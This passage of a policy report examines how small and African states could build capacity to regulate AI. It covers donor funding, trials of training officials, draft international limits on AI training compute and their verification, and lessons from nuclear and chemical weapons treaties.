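Donors have their own interests in the result. European governments want other countries to adopt rules like theirs, the United States promotes exports of American AI systems, and China offers infrastructure. A country that accepts help from all of them risks the same clash of concepts as Kenya, which has a European-style bill and a partly Chinese roadmap.

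### The proposed $200 million fund

The Lawyers Hub, a digital law organisation in Nairobi, and the AFD have proposed a larger and steadier source of money. Their report, launched at the 2026 Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi, calls for an Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund of $200 million over five years, according to iAfrica (2026). Its five proposals on cooperation between Africa and Europe also include a regular dialogue on AI rules between the two continents' data protection authorities.

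The two organisations argue that African governments write strategies faster than they build the institutions to carry them out. Zimbabwe's 2026 strategy provides for several new bodies, but none is operating yet. They think Kenya's AI bill would be credible only if the proposed commissioner were properly funded from the first day. They also point to South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy after readers found references in it that AI had made up. A ministry that missed such errors would also struggle to check a company's technical file.

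Another argument for building this capacity is that it could give African states more influence over AI rules. These states remain largely absent from the bodies that write AI standards, and European rules impose costs on African firms that had no part in drafting them. Officials who can test a system or criticise a draft standard would have something useful to contribute to those bodies. The argument is plausible, but skill alone will not get a small state a seat on them.

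The $200 million is a modest sum. Split evenly among the African Union's 55 members over five years, it comes to about $730,000 a year for each country, roughly a ninth of what Kenya spends on its data protection office. That could pay for a handful of specialists in each country, or for one decent office in each of about six countries. It is also 2 per cent of the headline figure for the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and UNDP launched the same year to promote AI's contribution to jobs and growth.

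How the fund spent its money would matter more than its size. Paying for another round of strategies would add to the problem that its sponsors describe, but paying for investigators, test equipment and legal costs would make it one of the first large sources of outside money for enforcing AI rules. iAfrica's account of the proposal names no donor that has agreed to pay.

### What evaluations of institutional reform have found

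No independent evaluation appears to have measured whether UNESCO's assessments, or any donor's support for AI rules, improved enforcement. UNESCO plans to use McGovern funding to compare its completed assessments and refine the method, but it would be reviewing its own work. Foresight's lessons from Chile have the same limitation.

The World Bank has the closest comparable long record, because it has lent money for government reform for decades and its Independent Evaluation Group reports to its board, not its managers. The group's *Public Sector Reform: What Works and Why?* (2008) reviewed the Bank's support from 1999 to 2006. Most countries that borrowed for such reforms improved in some respect. Results were usually good for public finance, tax administration and transparency, but civil service reform usually brought no improvement. Anti-corruption laws and commissions rarely succeeded,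 often because politicians and courts did not support them.

The reasons for this pattern are open to argument, but one is fairly clear. A finance minister wants more tax revenue, can measure it every month, and will back the officials who collect it, whereas an anti-corruption commission makes enemies in the cabinet and its results are harder to measure. An AI regulator would be more like the tax office when it pursued small lenders, and more like the commission when it questioned the government's own software or a foreign company's new data centre.

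The same group examined training in *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), when the Bank was spending an estimated $720 million a year on it. Most participants learned something, but the training improved their institutions' ability to do their work only about half the time. It tended to succeed when the teaching was good, the content fitted the job, and the workplace helped people use what they had learned.

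Both reviews are old, and they compare institutions mainly with their own past, so they cannot separate the effect of a loan from whatever else a government was doing. But the same gap between learning and institutional change can arise in AI. An official can complete an excellent course on auditing algorithms and return to an office that has no legal power to demand a model, or nobody to sign the letter requesting one.

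### Trials of training officials

Randomised trials isolate the effect of support by choosing at random who receives it. *Can Training Improve Organizational Culture?* (Azulai, Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2020) reports a trial with Ghana's civil service. The training taught mid-level central government officials to find ways to improve how their own offices worked and to act on them. Some officials took only the individual training, while others also had trainer-led sessions with their whole team.

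In Ghana, individual training for officials improved both their performance and the culture of their offices, and the effects were still visible six to eighteen months later. Adding team sessions brought no further gains and seems to have weakened the effect. The results are encouraging because the training was cheap and Ghana's own Civil Service Training Centre gave it, without relying on foreign consultants. But the training helped officials do familiar work better by encouraging them to take the initiative, which would not teach them new skills such as how to examine a scoring model.

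Mehmood, Naseer and Chen tested training in something closer to technical knowledge in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021). Econometrics uses statistics to work out, among other things, what causes what. They worked with Pakistani officials whom they describe as deputy ministers. One randomly chosen group studied a textbook on cause and effect, with lectures and writing exercises. The other took a similar course based on a self-help book, so that attention alone would not explain any difference between the groups.

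The Pakistani officials who studied statistics did better in later assessments of research methods and came to value quantitative evidence more. They were also about twice as likely to choose a policy supported by a randomised trial. Training can change how senior people judge evidence, which would help a commissioner to read an expert's report on a biased model, though it would not make her an expert. The Pakistani officials had also passed a very competitive examination, and a small data protection office may not have such strong candidates to train.

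A trial with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan is closer to enforcement. *Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports on four reforms in 162 police stations. Training in professional skills and a freeze on frequent staff transfers both made the police more effective and left crime victims more satisfied. Community observers and a rota with a guaranteed day off had no reliable effect. These two reforms needed continuing cooperation from station heads, who often did not provide it.

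The transfer freeze matters for AI regulators because an office gains very little if it trains an analyst for two years and then loses her. The police result also suggests that donors should prefer support that doesn't depend on a manager's daily enthusiasm.

Two further trials worked with a regulator of firms, the pollution authority in Gujarat, another Indian state. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists estimated that inspections targeted by the inspectors themselves cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Funding more inspections therefore achieves less than it seems to unless staff know which factories to inspect.

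The earlier Gujarat trial, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), concerned the private auditors who measured factories' emissions. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the 473 factories in the trial, researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

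Of these trials, this one applies best to AI regulation, because it changed who paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, and neither depends on the technology. Kenya's data protection office relies partly on accredited auditors whom the audited firms pay. An inspector hired by a data centre operator under a risk agreement would face the same temptation. Assigning inspectors at random and paying them from a central fund would cost a small state little. Establishing what a cluster of chips has computed is harder than measuring smoke, so the team that rechecks the inspectors' work would need better tools than Gujarat's had.

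### Paying for reports or paying for people

A common complaint about this kind of aid is that donors fund reports and workshops when regulators need staff, and it has some merit. Donors can set a delivery date for a report and put their logo on it, and no company will sue them over it. Meanwhile, Kenya's data protection office has warned that it may lack the money to open new regional offices on time.

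Donors reasonably reply that wages are the one cost a state should cover itself. Investigators paid by a foreign agency leave when the programme ends, and the office loses what they know. Higher donor salaries can also draw the best people away from other public bodies. Most importantly, a regulator has to be independent. A firm fined by Kenya's commissioner could argue in court that her investigators were paid by a foreign government whose companies compete with it. Funding a report or a course avoids these problems.

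Trials of pay rises have had mixed results, and paying existing staff more does not necessarily make them work better. In *Double for Nothing?* (2018), De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues studied an Indonesian reform that doubled the base pay of eligible teachers. Teachers in the randomly chosen schools that got the rise early were happier and less likely to need a second job, but after two and three years their pupils had learned no more than pupils in other schools.

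In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi had the Mexican government advertise the same public jobs at 3,750 pesos a month in some places and 5,000 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage drew more able applicants, who were no less interested in public service, and more of those offered a job accepted it. An AI regulator's position looks much more like the Mexican case than the Indonesian one, because it has to compete with banks and technology companies for staff. Training alone could make a shortage worse by preparing officials for better-paid jobs elsewhere.

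The argument about wages is a good reason for donors not to pay permanent salaries, but it does not justify funding only reports. Donors could pay for case costs, such as an outside laboratory to test a lender's model or a lawyer for an appeal. They could also fund extra posts for a fixed term, paying a smaller share each year, with the treasury promising in writing to take over the posts. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has helped to pay for small national offices for decades, so long-term support for staff is possible when governments agree on what the staff should do. For AI, a first test would be whether the next readiness assessment estimates the cost of its recommendations and has a finance ministry official sign them.

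## What a risk agreement would ask of a state with few AI chips

A donor can plan long-term support for an office only once governments have settled what the office has to do. They have settled very little about dangerous AI development, and as of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits or monitors the training of advanced AI models.

### Where negotiations stand

The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what AI models anyone may train. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a further agreement in July, but setting up an organisation does not in itself limit what its members do.

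Most recent moves toward an agreement have been statements. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call for control of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan were among the leaders who signed it, but the United States and China did not sign. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for companies to test models before release, for governments to share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. A few days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the UN to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves most details for later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026)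 reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt.

In November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models, share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Sierra Leone could set up such a channel with a short law and a small office. The declaration refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a government without specialists could adopt another country's standards.

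The United States and China train most of the leading AI models, so an agreement without them would cover little. At a summit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump intended to leave US regulation of advanced AI unchanged.

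Smaller states cannot make up for this with numbers. About 100 of them wanted negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the UN talks ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Faisal, *UN Talks on AI Killer Robots End With No Binding Rules*, 2026). Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a treaty (Mills, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026).

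Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, an agreement could arrive suddenly after years of delay, with deadlines much too short for building a regulator, which is a reason to work out the duties in advance.

### The most detailed draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and call their numbers best guesses.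 Governments would probably sign something weaker, so the draft is best read as an upper limit on what a state with few AI chips might have to do.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. To make these limits enforceable, the draft also bars any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s from operating outside a declared and monitored site. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed that threshold if kept in one building, so the rule could apply to a university laboratory.

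The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could admit other members. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Ordinary members could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. The head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk, so a national office would have to follow changes quickly. Council members would pay the regular budget, but none of the fifteen articles provides money for other members' officials.

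An ordinary member would have to:

- pass laws that enforce the training limits, punish forbidden research and protect whistleblowers;
- name or create an agency that knows the country's AI researchers and explains to them what the agreement forbids;
- find every group of chips above the limit within 120 days, move it to a declared site and send in a register with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, then update the register at least every 90 days;
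- give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or across a border, and wait for approval;
- accept permanent monitoring at declared sites, and open any other suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's demand;
- acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain the matter within five days;
- stop and report any unapproved training run that it discovers.

Many of these duties apply even to a state with no chips. It would still need the laws, the agency and someone to answer calls, and it would have to search for chips before anyone could rely on its empty register. The draft allows about four months for the whole search, while Kenya took a year just to appoint a data protection commissioner after its law came into force.

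A competent office also serves a small state's own interests. The draft permits "protective actions" against anyone who is credibly building superintelligence, starting with sanctions and, as a last resort, possibly including sabotage or military strikes. If satellite images show an unexplained building with heavy cooling equipment, a ministry with good records can explain it within five days, while one without records has to rely on the owner's word.

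The research rules could be a heavier burden than the paperwork. Kenya's roadmap provides for large language models to be trained in the country by 2030. Under the draft, a training run above 10²² FLOP could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing and the technical body had received access to all the code and data. The data may include Kenyans' personal information, so the data protection commissioner would have an interest in how foreigners examined it. The draft provides for supervised access and access logs, and forbids inspectors from removing storage devices. Members also could not teach or publish research that the technical body had banned, which would affect even universities without large computers.

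Milder agreements would require far less of most states. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test frontier models for their usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before wide release. A state with no developers or large data centres would have almost no part in checking compliance.

### Four kinds of state

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded, and China had about 15 per cent. The same year, University of Oxford researchers found that only about thirty countries had data centres where cloud companies rented out AI chips. Most African countries had none. Both counts are more than a year old, and they cover only part of the world's chips because operators do not publish everything, but the concentration is too strong for these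 gaps to reverse it.

States with few chips can still differ a good deal in what they would have to do:

| Kind of state | Chip register | Import records | Site access | Research rules | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large sites | Empty, but backed by a search | Watch for first arrivals | A rare inspection of a suspected site | A law and a contact person | A channel for whistleblowers |
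| Host of foreign-owned sites | Every chip at every site | Match deliveries to sites | Permanent monitoring | Know which customers train models | Unapproved runs by customers |
| Transit or trading point | Chips held in warehouses | The main duty: notice of each onward shipment | Ports, warehouses and sales records | Little beyond the law | Missing or diverted shipments |
| Builder of models | Every chip at every site | Match deliveries to sites | Monitoring, and approval of larger runs | An agency that knows the researchers and can punish them | Unapproved runs and accidental discoveries |

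Some countries fit more than one row. Singapore, for example, is a trading centre and also builds language models. A country can change rows quickly. Kenya has no large AI site yet. It would become a host if foreign customers rented space in the planned data centre at Baringo, and a builder if the government met its target for language models.

Transit states are an unusual case because AI chips may pass through their warehouses without being used there. Their work would resemble administering the export permits that some governments already require for these chips. A customs service could do most of it if its staff could recognize the chips.

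### What an official would have to see

Suppose that a foreign cloud company installs 512 H100s in a rented hall outside Nairobi. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, they cost about $16 million. They arrive in 64 servers, which would fit in one lorry and draw roughly 650 kilowatts at full load, before cooling. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they work at half speed. The site then performs:

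512 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 2.56 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Dividing a limit by this rate gives the time it takes to reach it. For 10²² FLOP that is about 39,000 seconds, or 11 hours. The same sum for other clusters gives:

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of older models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
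| 512 | 11 hours | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the ban on new models. They assume a less precise number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, and their draft counts the extra operations in full. An official should therefore plan for half the times in the table. The Nairobi site could pass the first limit in under six hours and the threshold for the ban in 23 days.

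The register alone would not catch this. If the operator updated its entries every 90 days, a customer could start and finish a forbidden run between two updates, and the register would correctly show 512 chips both times. The official needs to know what the chips did, and she has several kinds of record to work from:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Import papers and serial numbers | How many chips arrived, when and for whom | Chips already in the country, and later resale |
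| Electricity use | That the site worked hard for weeks | Whether it trained a model or answered users' questions |
| Network equipment | Whether the chips can work together on one large run | What they computed |
| The operator's job records | Customer, dates, number of chips and use for each job | False or missing entries |
| A repeat of part of a job on trusted chips | Whether the job records are true | Jobs that nobody declared |

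Customs codes are broad, so import papers can list a server with eight H100s under the same heading as an ordinary server. To tell them apart, an official would need the model numbers from the invoice or a colleague at the port to open the box.

The job records matter most. For each job, the office would record the customer, the model the job changed, when it started and stopped, how many chips it used and how busy they were. It would then add up the jobs that trained the same model. A customer who trains for ten hours on Monday and ten more on Thursday has passed 10²² FLOP, although neither session did alone. If the customer does the second half in another country, neither government's records show the total. Only the technical body could combine the two sets of records, and only if both offices identified the customer and the model in the same way.

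She also has to know whether the model was new. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download. A Nairobi firm that adapted one of them to Swahili on all 512 chips would break the 10²³ limit on the fifth day, perhaps without knowing the limit existed. A small state's first case seems more likely to be an accident like this than a secret attempt at superintelligence. The draft allows the technical body to grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, but the firm would have to know about the limit to request one.

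A simpler rule might suit a state with few engineers. Training a large model across many chips requires much faster connections between them than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. A government could license a site only for running models and require slow network cables between the servers. An inspector can check cables more easily than job records. The operator could swap the cables after an inspection, so the inspector would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits. The rule could also weaken if new training methods work over slower connections.

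### Who does the checking

The official would not have to do everything herself. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle show compliance without the others:

| Layer | Who would mainly run it | What the host state would do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip that log its activity | Chip makers and the states that vet the design | Keep untested chips out of declared sites |
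| Devices that read the traffic between chips | International inspectors | Admit them and protect the equipment |
| Sensors for power and similar signals, with repeats of declared jobs | International inspectors | Admit them and supply the job records |
| Whistleblowers | Staff at the site | Pass the law and stop reprisals |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors | Give access and guard against abuse |
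| National intelligence | Mostly large states | Refrain from interfering |

The technical layers require very little work from the host's engineers, but they are not ready, and the chip features still raise unresolved security questions. Until that changes, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors would probably have to stay at the sites or the chips would have to be switched off. A permanent foreign team would need visas, security passes and legal immunity, which the host state's foreign ministry can arrange.

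Whistleblower programmes are the easiest layer to start. Few technicians in a small country can install 64 servers of this kind, so a secret site would be hard to staff without somebody noticing. But if only a dozen people worked there, the owner could probably guess who had talked. The draft would have members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and a Kenyan technician might trust that more than a promise from her own government.

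Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They leave the smaller sites to domestic authorities, which can require owners to register, examine sales records and interview people who build data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips used for several months.

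The 512 chips in Nairobi are too few for satellites to find reliably or for most verification research to cover, yet they can exceed the draft's main limit in six weeks. Only the Kenyan government is well placed to find them, and it would use the same legal tools that its data protection office already uses.

### How many states need real capacity?

There is a good case that very few states need regulatory capacity for such an agreement. The chip supply chain is narrow, with Nvidia designing the vast majority of AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its declared site, so a poor country's customs service would be a second check on what the technical body already knew. States outside the agreement could not buy chips from members. Skilled people are scarce too,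 as Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. On this view, capacity in the United States, China and a few dozen host states would be enough, and training programmes for other states would waste money.

The same report also contains the case against this. It argues for a worldwide halt on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even one failure would be unacceptable. Tracking new chips does nothing about those already sold, which buyers may have resold several times. The risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and 512 of them can do the same work in Lesotho as in Texas. A developer trying to avoid inspectors would also look for the member state with the weakest regulatory office.

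Small clusters would matter more if training needed less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a result that took 512 chips 45 days would need about 171 chips after one year, 57 after two and 19 after three. Soon afterwards it would need only 16 chips, which nobody has to declare. Faster chips would bring that point sooner. The draft would ban the research behind these gains and let the technical body lower the limits if some of the research continued anyway. Each lower limit would add sites to the national registers, of a kind that only domestic officials can find. A few capable states might be enough for a long time if the research ban worked. Otherwise, the number of states that needed capable offices would grow every year, until training could be done on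 ordinary computers, which even those offices could not track.

The second view is right that gaps matter, but the agreement needs complete coverage of chips, not a skilled inspectorate in every capital. A small state could forbid clusters above the limit and let its firms rent chips abroad. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, because renting computing power remotely is already common. African governments that want their own data centres might disagree. A regional team could visit the few sites that exist, as Wiaterek and her co-authors propose for testing models. Nuclear safeguards similarly place lighter duties on states with little nuclear material.

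A regional team would still need each state to stop shipments, make owners declare their chips and let inspectors in. For a state like Sierra Leone, that might mean one law, a few trained customs officers and a named official with a deputy. A host like Kenya in 2030 would need people in place before the site opened who can audit job records, because the machines could reach the first limit within hours of starting.

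An office that exists only on paper could be worse than openly lacking one. Other states can send inspectors if a government admits that it cannot search for chips, but if it files registers every 90 days without visiting anyone, they may rely on those registers instead. Isomorphic mimicry is therefore more dangerous here than in consumer protection.

Whether a government would do the work honestly depends on what it gets in return. Balakrishnan told the UN that a lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets". The draft gives ordinary members no vote, but it gives them the right to buy and run AI chips, which non-members would lose. That is a strong incentive for Kenya, which wants three AI data centres. A country with no plans to buy chips would be doing the work mainly for other countries' security, and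 would have good reason to ask those countries to pay for it.

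## Nuclear and chemical weapons rules: what small states had to do

Many small states have no reactors and no chemical weapons, but two treaties require them to name a responsible office, pass laws and report to an international body. A Security Council resolution also requires them to control weapons-related materials. These duties mainly protect other countries. They go back decades, so there is a long record of how governments with few officials handle obligations about a technology they barely have.

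### Nuclear safeguards where there is little to guard

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also agree to safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country.

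The state then needs an authority that deals with the IAEA and a system of accounts for nuclear material. The accounts work like stocktaking in a shop. A laboratory starts from its last count, adds what it has received, subtracts what it has sent away, and then weighs what is actually there:

last count + receipts − removals − new count = material unaccounted for

A laboratory that held 120 kilograms of uranium, received 30 and sent away 10 should have 140. If it measures only 139.5 kilograms, inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing half kilogram. The laboratory also lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material. The authority sends the list to the IAEA, whose inspectors can compare it with their own measurements.

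A regional body can share this work. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency that accounts for their nuclear material, and the European Commission deals with the IAEA for EU members. Wiaterek and her co-authors want African states to pool their AI expertise in a similar way, though the two existing bodies oversee nuclear industries large enough to justify a permanent staff.

Many countries have almost no nuclear material, perhaps some depleted uranium that shields a hospital's radiotherapy machine. For them the IAEA offers a Small Quantities Protocol, an annex that suspends most of the detailed duties in the safeguards agreement. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* dates the standard text to 1974. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and held less than certain limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural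 uranium.

The original protocol suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out checks in the country. Without these, nobody could confirm that an exempt state really had little material. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a revised text that restores both. It also requires a state to tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and it is not open to states that already have or plan one. Small states still avoid most routine reporting.

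Switching to the revised text takes little more than an exchange of letters with the IAEA, but 32 states still had the original protocol at the end of 2019. By 30 June 2025 that number had fallen to 13, and 86 states had the revised text, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Zambia, Mongolia and four other states amended or gave up the original text in the year to 30 June 2025.

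The IAEA has put some pressure on the rest. For 2019 it concluded that declared nuclear material in these states remained in peaceful use. It has since stopped drawing any conclusion about them, because it has neither an initial report nor a right to check. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board of Governors that this was still a concern. The pressure may be working, since there were six changes in a year, compared with three in 2019, but a state with no nuclear plans loses little if the IAEA draws no conclusion about it.

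### Late and missing reports

Detailed figures on reporting are scarce because the IAEA restricts the annual report that contains them. The edition for 2019, IAEA (2020), is available because a blog on arms control law posted it.

The additional protocol is a further agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear-related activities and gives inspectors wider access. For 2019 the IAEA received declarations from 113 states, about 80 per cent of those with such a protocol in force. Another 23 states sent none, and 21 of these had a Small Quantities Protocol. Sixteen of the 23 had never sent their first declaration. Eighteen states were seriously late, ten of them not for the first time. In each of the seven years to 2019, more than 30 per cent of the states with an additional protocol had problems of this kind.

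Missing reports were therefore mostly a small-state problem, and late reports were too, though to a lesser extent. Thirteen of the 18 late states had no facility under safeguards. The other five did, so they had material to report and people who worked with it.

The IAEA also had trouble getting visas for its inspectors in around a tenth of states, so getting visas for foreign data-centre inspectors may be harder than it seems.

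A missing declaration from a state without uranium does little direct harm, but it limits what the IAEA can say about the state. Where an additional protocol is in force, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, which means that it has found no sign of hidden material or activities. It reached this conclusion for 69 states for 2019 and, according to the EU, for 75 states for 2025, with evaluations still under way for 63 others. That is an increase of only six states in six years, even with an established inspectorate. A government that wanted others to believe it had no hidden AI chips might also wait a long time, particularly if it was slow to answer letters.

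### What the IAEA's support has changed

The IAEA depends on national authorities for its information, so it trains them. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 specialists from 147 states, an average of two to three per state. It also runs a nine-month traineeship for young professionals. The eight trainees in 2024 included people from Rwanda, Togo, Namibia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An online portal, which 127 states had joined by mid-2025, handles reports and keeps a log of past correspondence. The log is useful when an office's only official leaves.

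The most intensive programme is COMPASS. After a pilot phase, it began a regular cycle in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. The IAEA first sends an advisory mission to find out what a country needs, then arranges help with partner governments. In one year the four countries received 20 activities between them, including two reviews of their regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. Xinhua reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) that the IAEA had completed the cycle by November 2026.

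These figures all count activities, and the IAEA has not published a measure of how much the four authorities have improved. It could probably produce one, since it already assesses national authorities with a questionnaire. It could compare the answers from COMPASS countries before and after the programme with those from similar countries that applied later.

At the end of 2019, ten members of the treaty had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. By June 2025 three were left, and Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. IAEA lawyers and foreign donors worked on many of these agreements, but it is impossible to say how many states would have signed without them. The report for 2019 has one encouraging sign about the quality of reporting. Among states with a comprehensive agreement and no Small Quantities Protocol, the number that failed to send all their nuclear accounts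 had fallen for three years in a row. These states have the most material, and so the most reason to keep a competent office.

### Chemical weapons: an office everywhere, full laws in two-thirds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Its 193 members, including those that have never had a chemical industry, must apply the ban to people and companies on their territory. Article VII requires each member to pass the necessary laws, including criminal penalties, and to name a "national authority" that deals with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

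Since 2013 the OPCW has judged national laws against seven "initial measures", the minimum for a member with no chemical weapons and no industrial plants to declare:

- definitions that match the convention's;
- controls on listed chemicals, with reports on imports and exports;
- a ban on the activities that the convention forbids;
- penalties for breaking the ban;
- application of the criminal law to the country's citizens abroad;
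- a legal basis for more detailed regulations;
- a national authority.

Almost every member has the last of these. Somalia is the only one that has not named an authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Progress on the laws has been much slower, as that overview and the OPCW's reports for OPCW (2021) and OPCW (2022) record:

| Year | Laws cover all seven measures | Laws cover some | No laws reported | Share with full laws |
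|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 | 57% |
| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 | 61% |
| 2022 | 122 | 36 | 35 | 63% |
| 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 | 66% |
| 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 67% |

That is about two more members with full laws each year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need more than thirty years. Progress has been slow despite attention from the OPCW, whose members agreed on an action plan for national laws in 2003.

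Of the 27 members with no laws, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, and some of those drafts have been stuck for years, so drafting is not the main obstacle. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's 2025 survey. Governments that explained their difficulties mentioned too few staff, high turnover, poor record-keeping and a lack of technical expertise. Some national authorities did not know which relevant laws their country had, because other ministries had not told them. A few governments reported weaker laws than they had reported before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor records.

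The OPCW has adapted its help to these problems. It reviews draft laws on request, brings officials together to compare their legislation, and pairs national authorities with more experienced ones. It started discussions on five such partnerships in the year to July 2025. Its Influential Visitors Programme is for countries where a bill has stalled. That year the programme brought four decision makers from one country to learn why the law mattered, and advised them on how to argue for it at home. The programme is tiny, but it is aimed at people who can put a bill on the parliamentary timetable, and a course for lawyers would not reach them.

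The seven measures are only a minimum. In a December 2025 statement (OPCW, 2025), the research organisations VERTIC and AFRICSIS, its African counterpart, argued that members also need export controls, chemical security rules and oversight of research with possible military uses.

The hardest part for small states may be keeping a law up to date. In 2019 members agreed to add new substances to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 members, including 13 of the 52 in Africa, had applied it in national law or needed no amendment to do so. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not reported to the OPCW.

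Under the AI risk agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, training limits could change overnight, and a parliament that needs five years to add a chemical to a schedule could not keep up. Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoid this delay because their laws refer directly to the convention's list, so the law can change when the list does. A national AI law could refer to the agreement's training limits in the same way. But some constitutions may not allow foreign officials to change what counts as a crime, and a government would have to settle that before signing.

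### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 goes further than either treaty because it binds every state, including those that signed neither. Governments must control their borders, ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and account for and secure the materials used to make them.

A committee of Security Council members tracks what states do. Its experts keep a matrix for each country, a long table in which each row is a measure, such as licensing chemical exports, and the entries record whether the state has a law on it and can punish violations. The experts draw on national reports and public documents, and the committee does not treat the matrices as a test of compliance.

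That caution is sensible, because an entry for a law does not show that customs officers enforce it. Counting the entries would also give a missing rule on uranium exports the same weight in Lesotho as in a country that exports uranium. The share of measures in place is therefore a weak guide to risk, for much the same reason that the AI indices are a weak guide to enforcement. The matrices are most useful to a government that wants a list of its own gaps before it asks for help.

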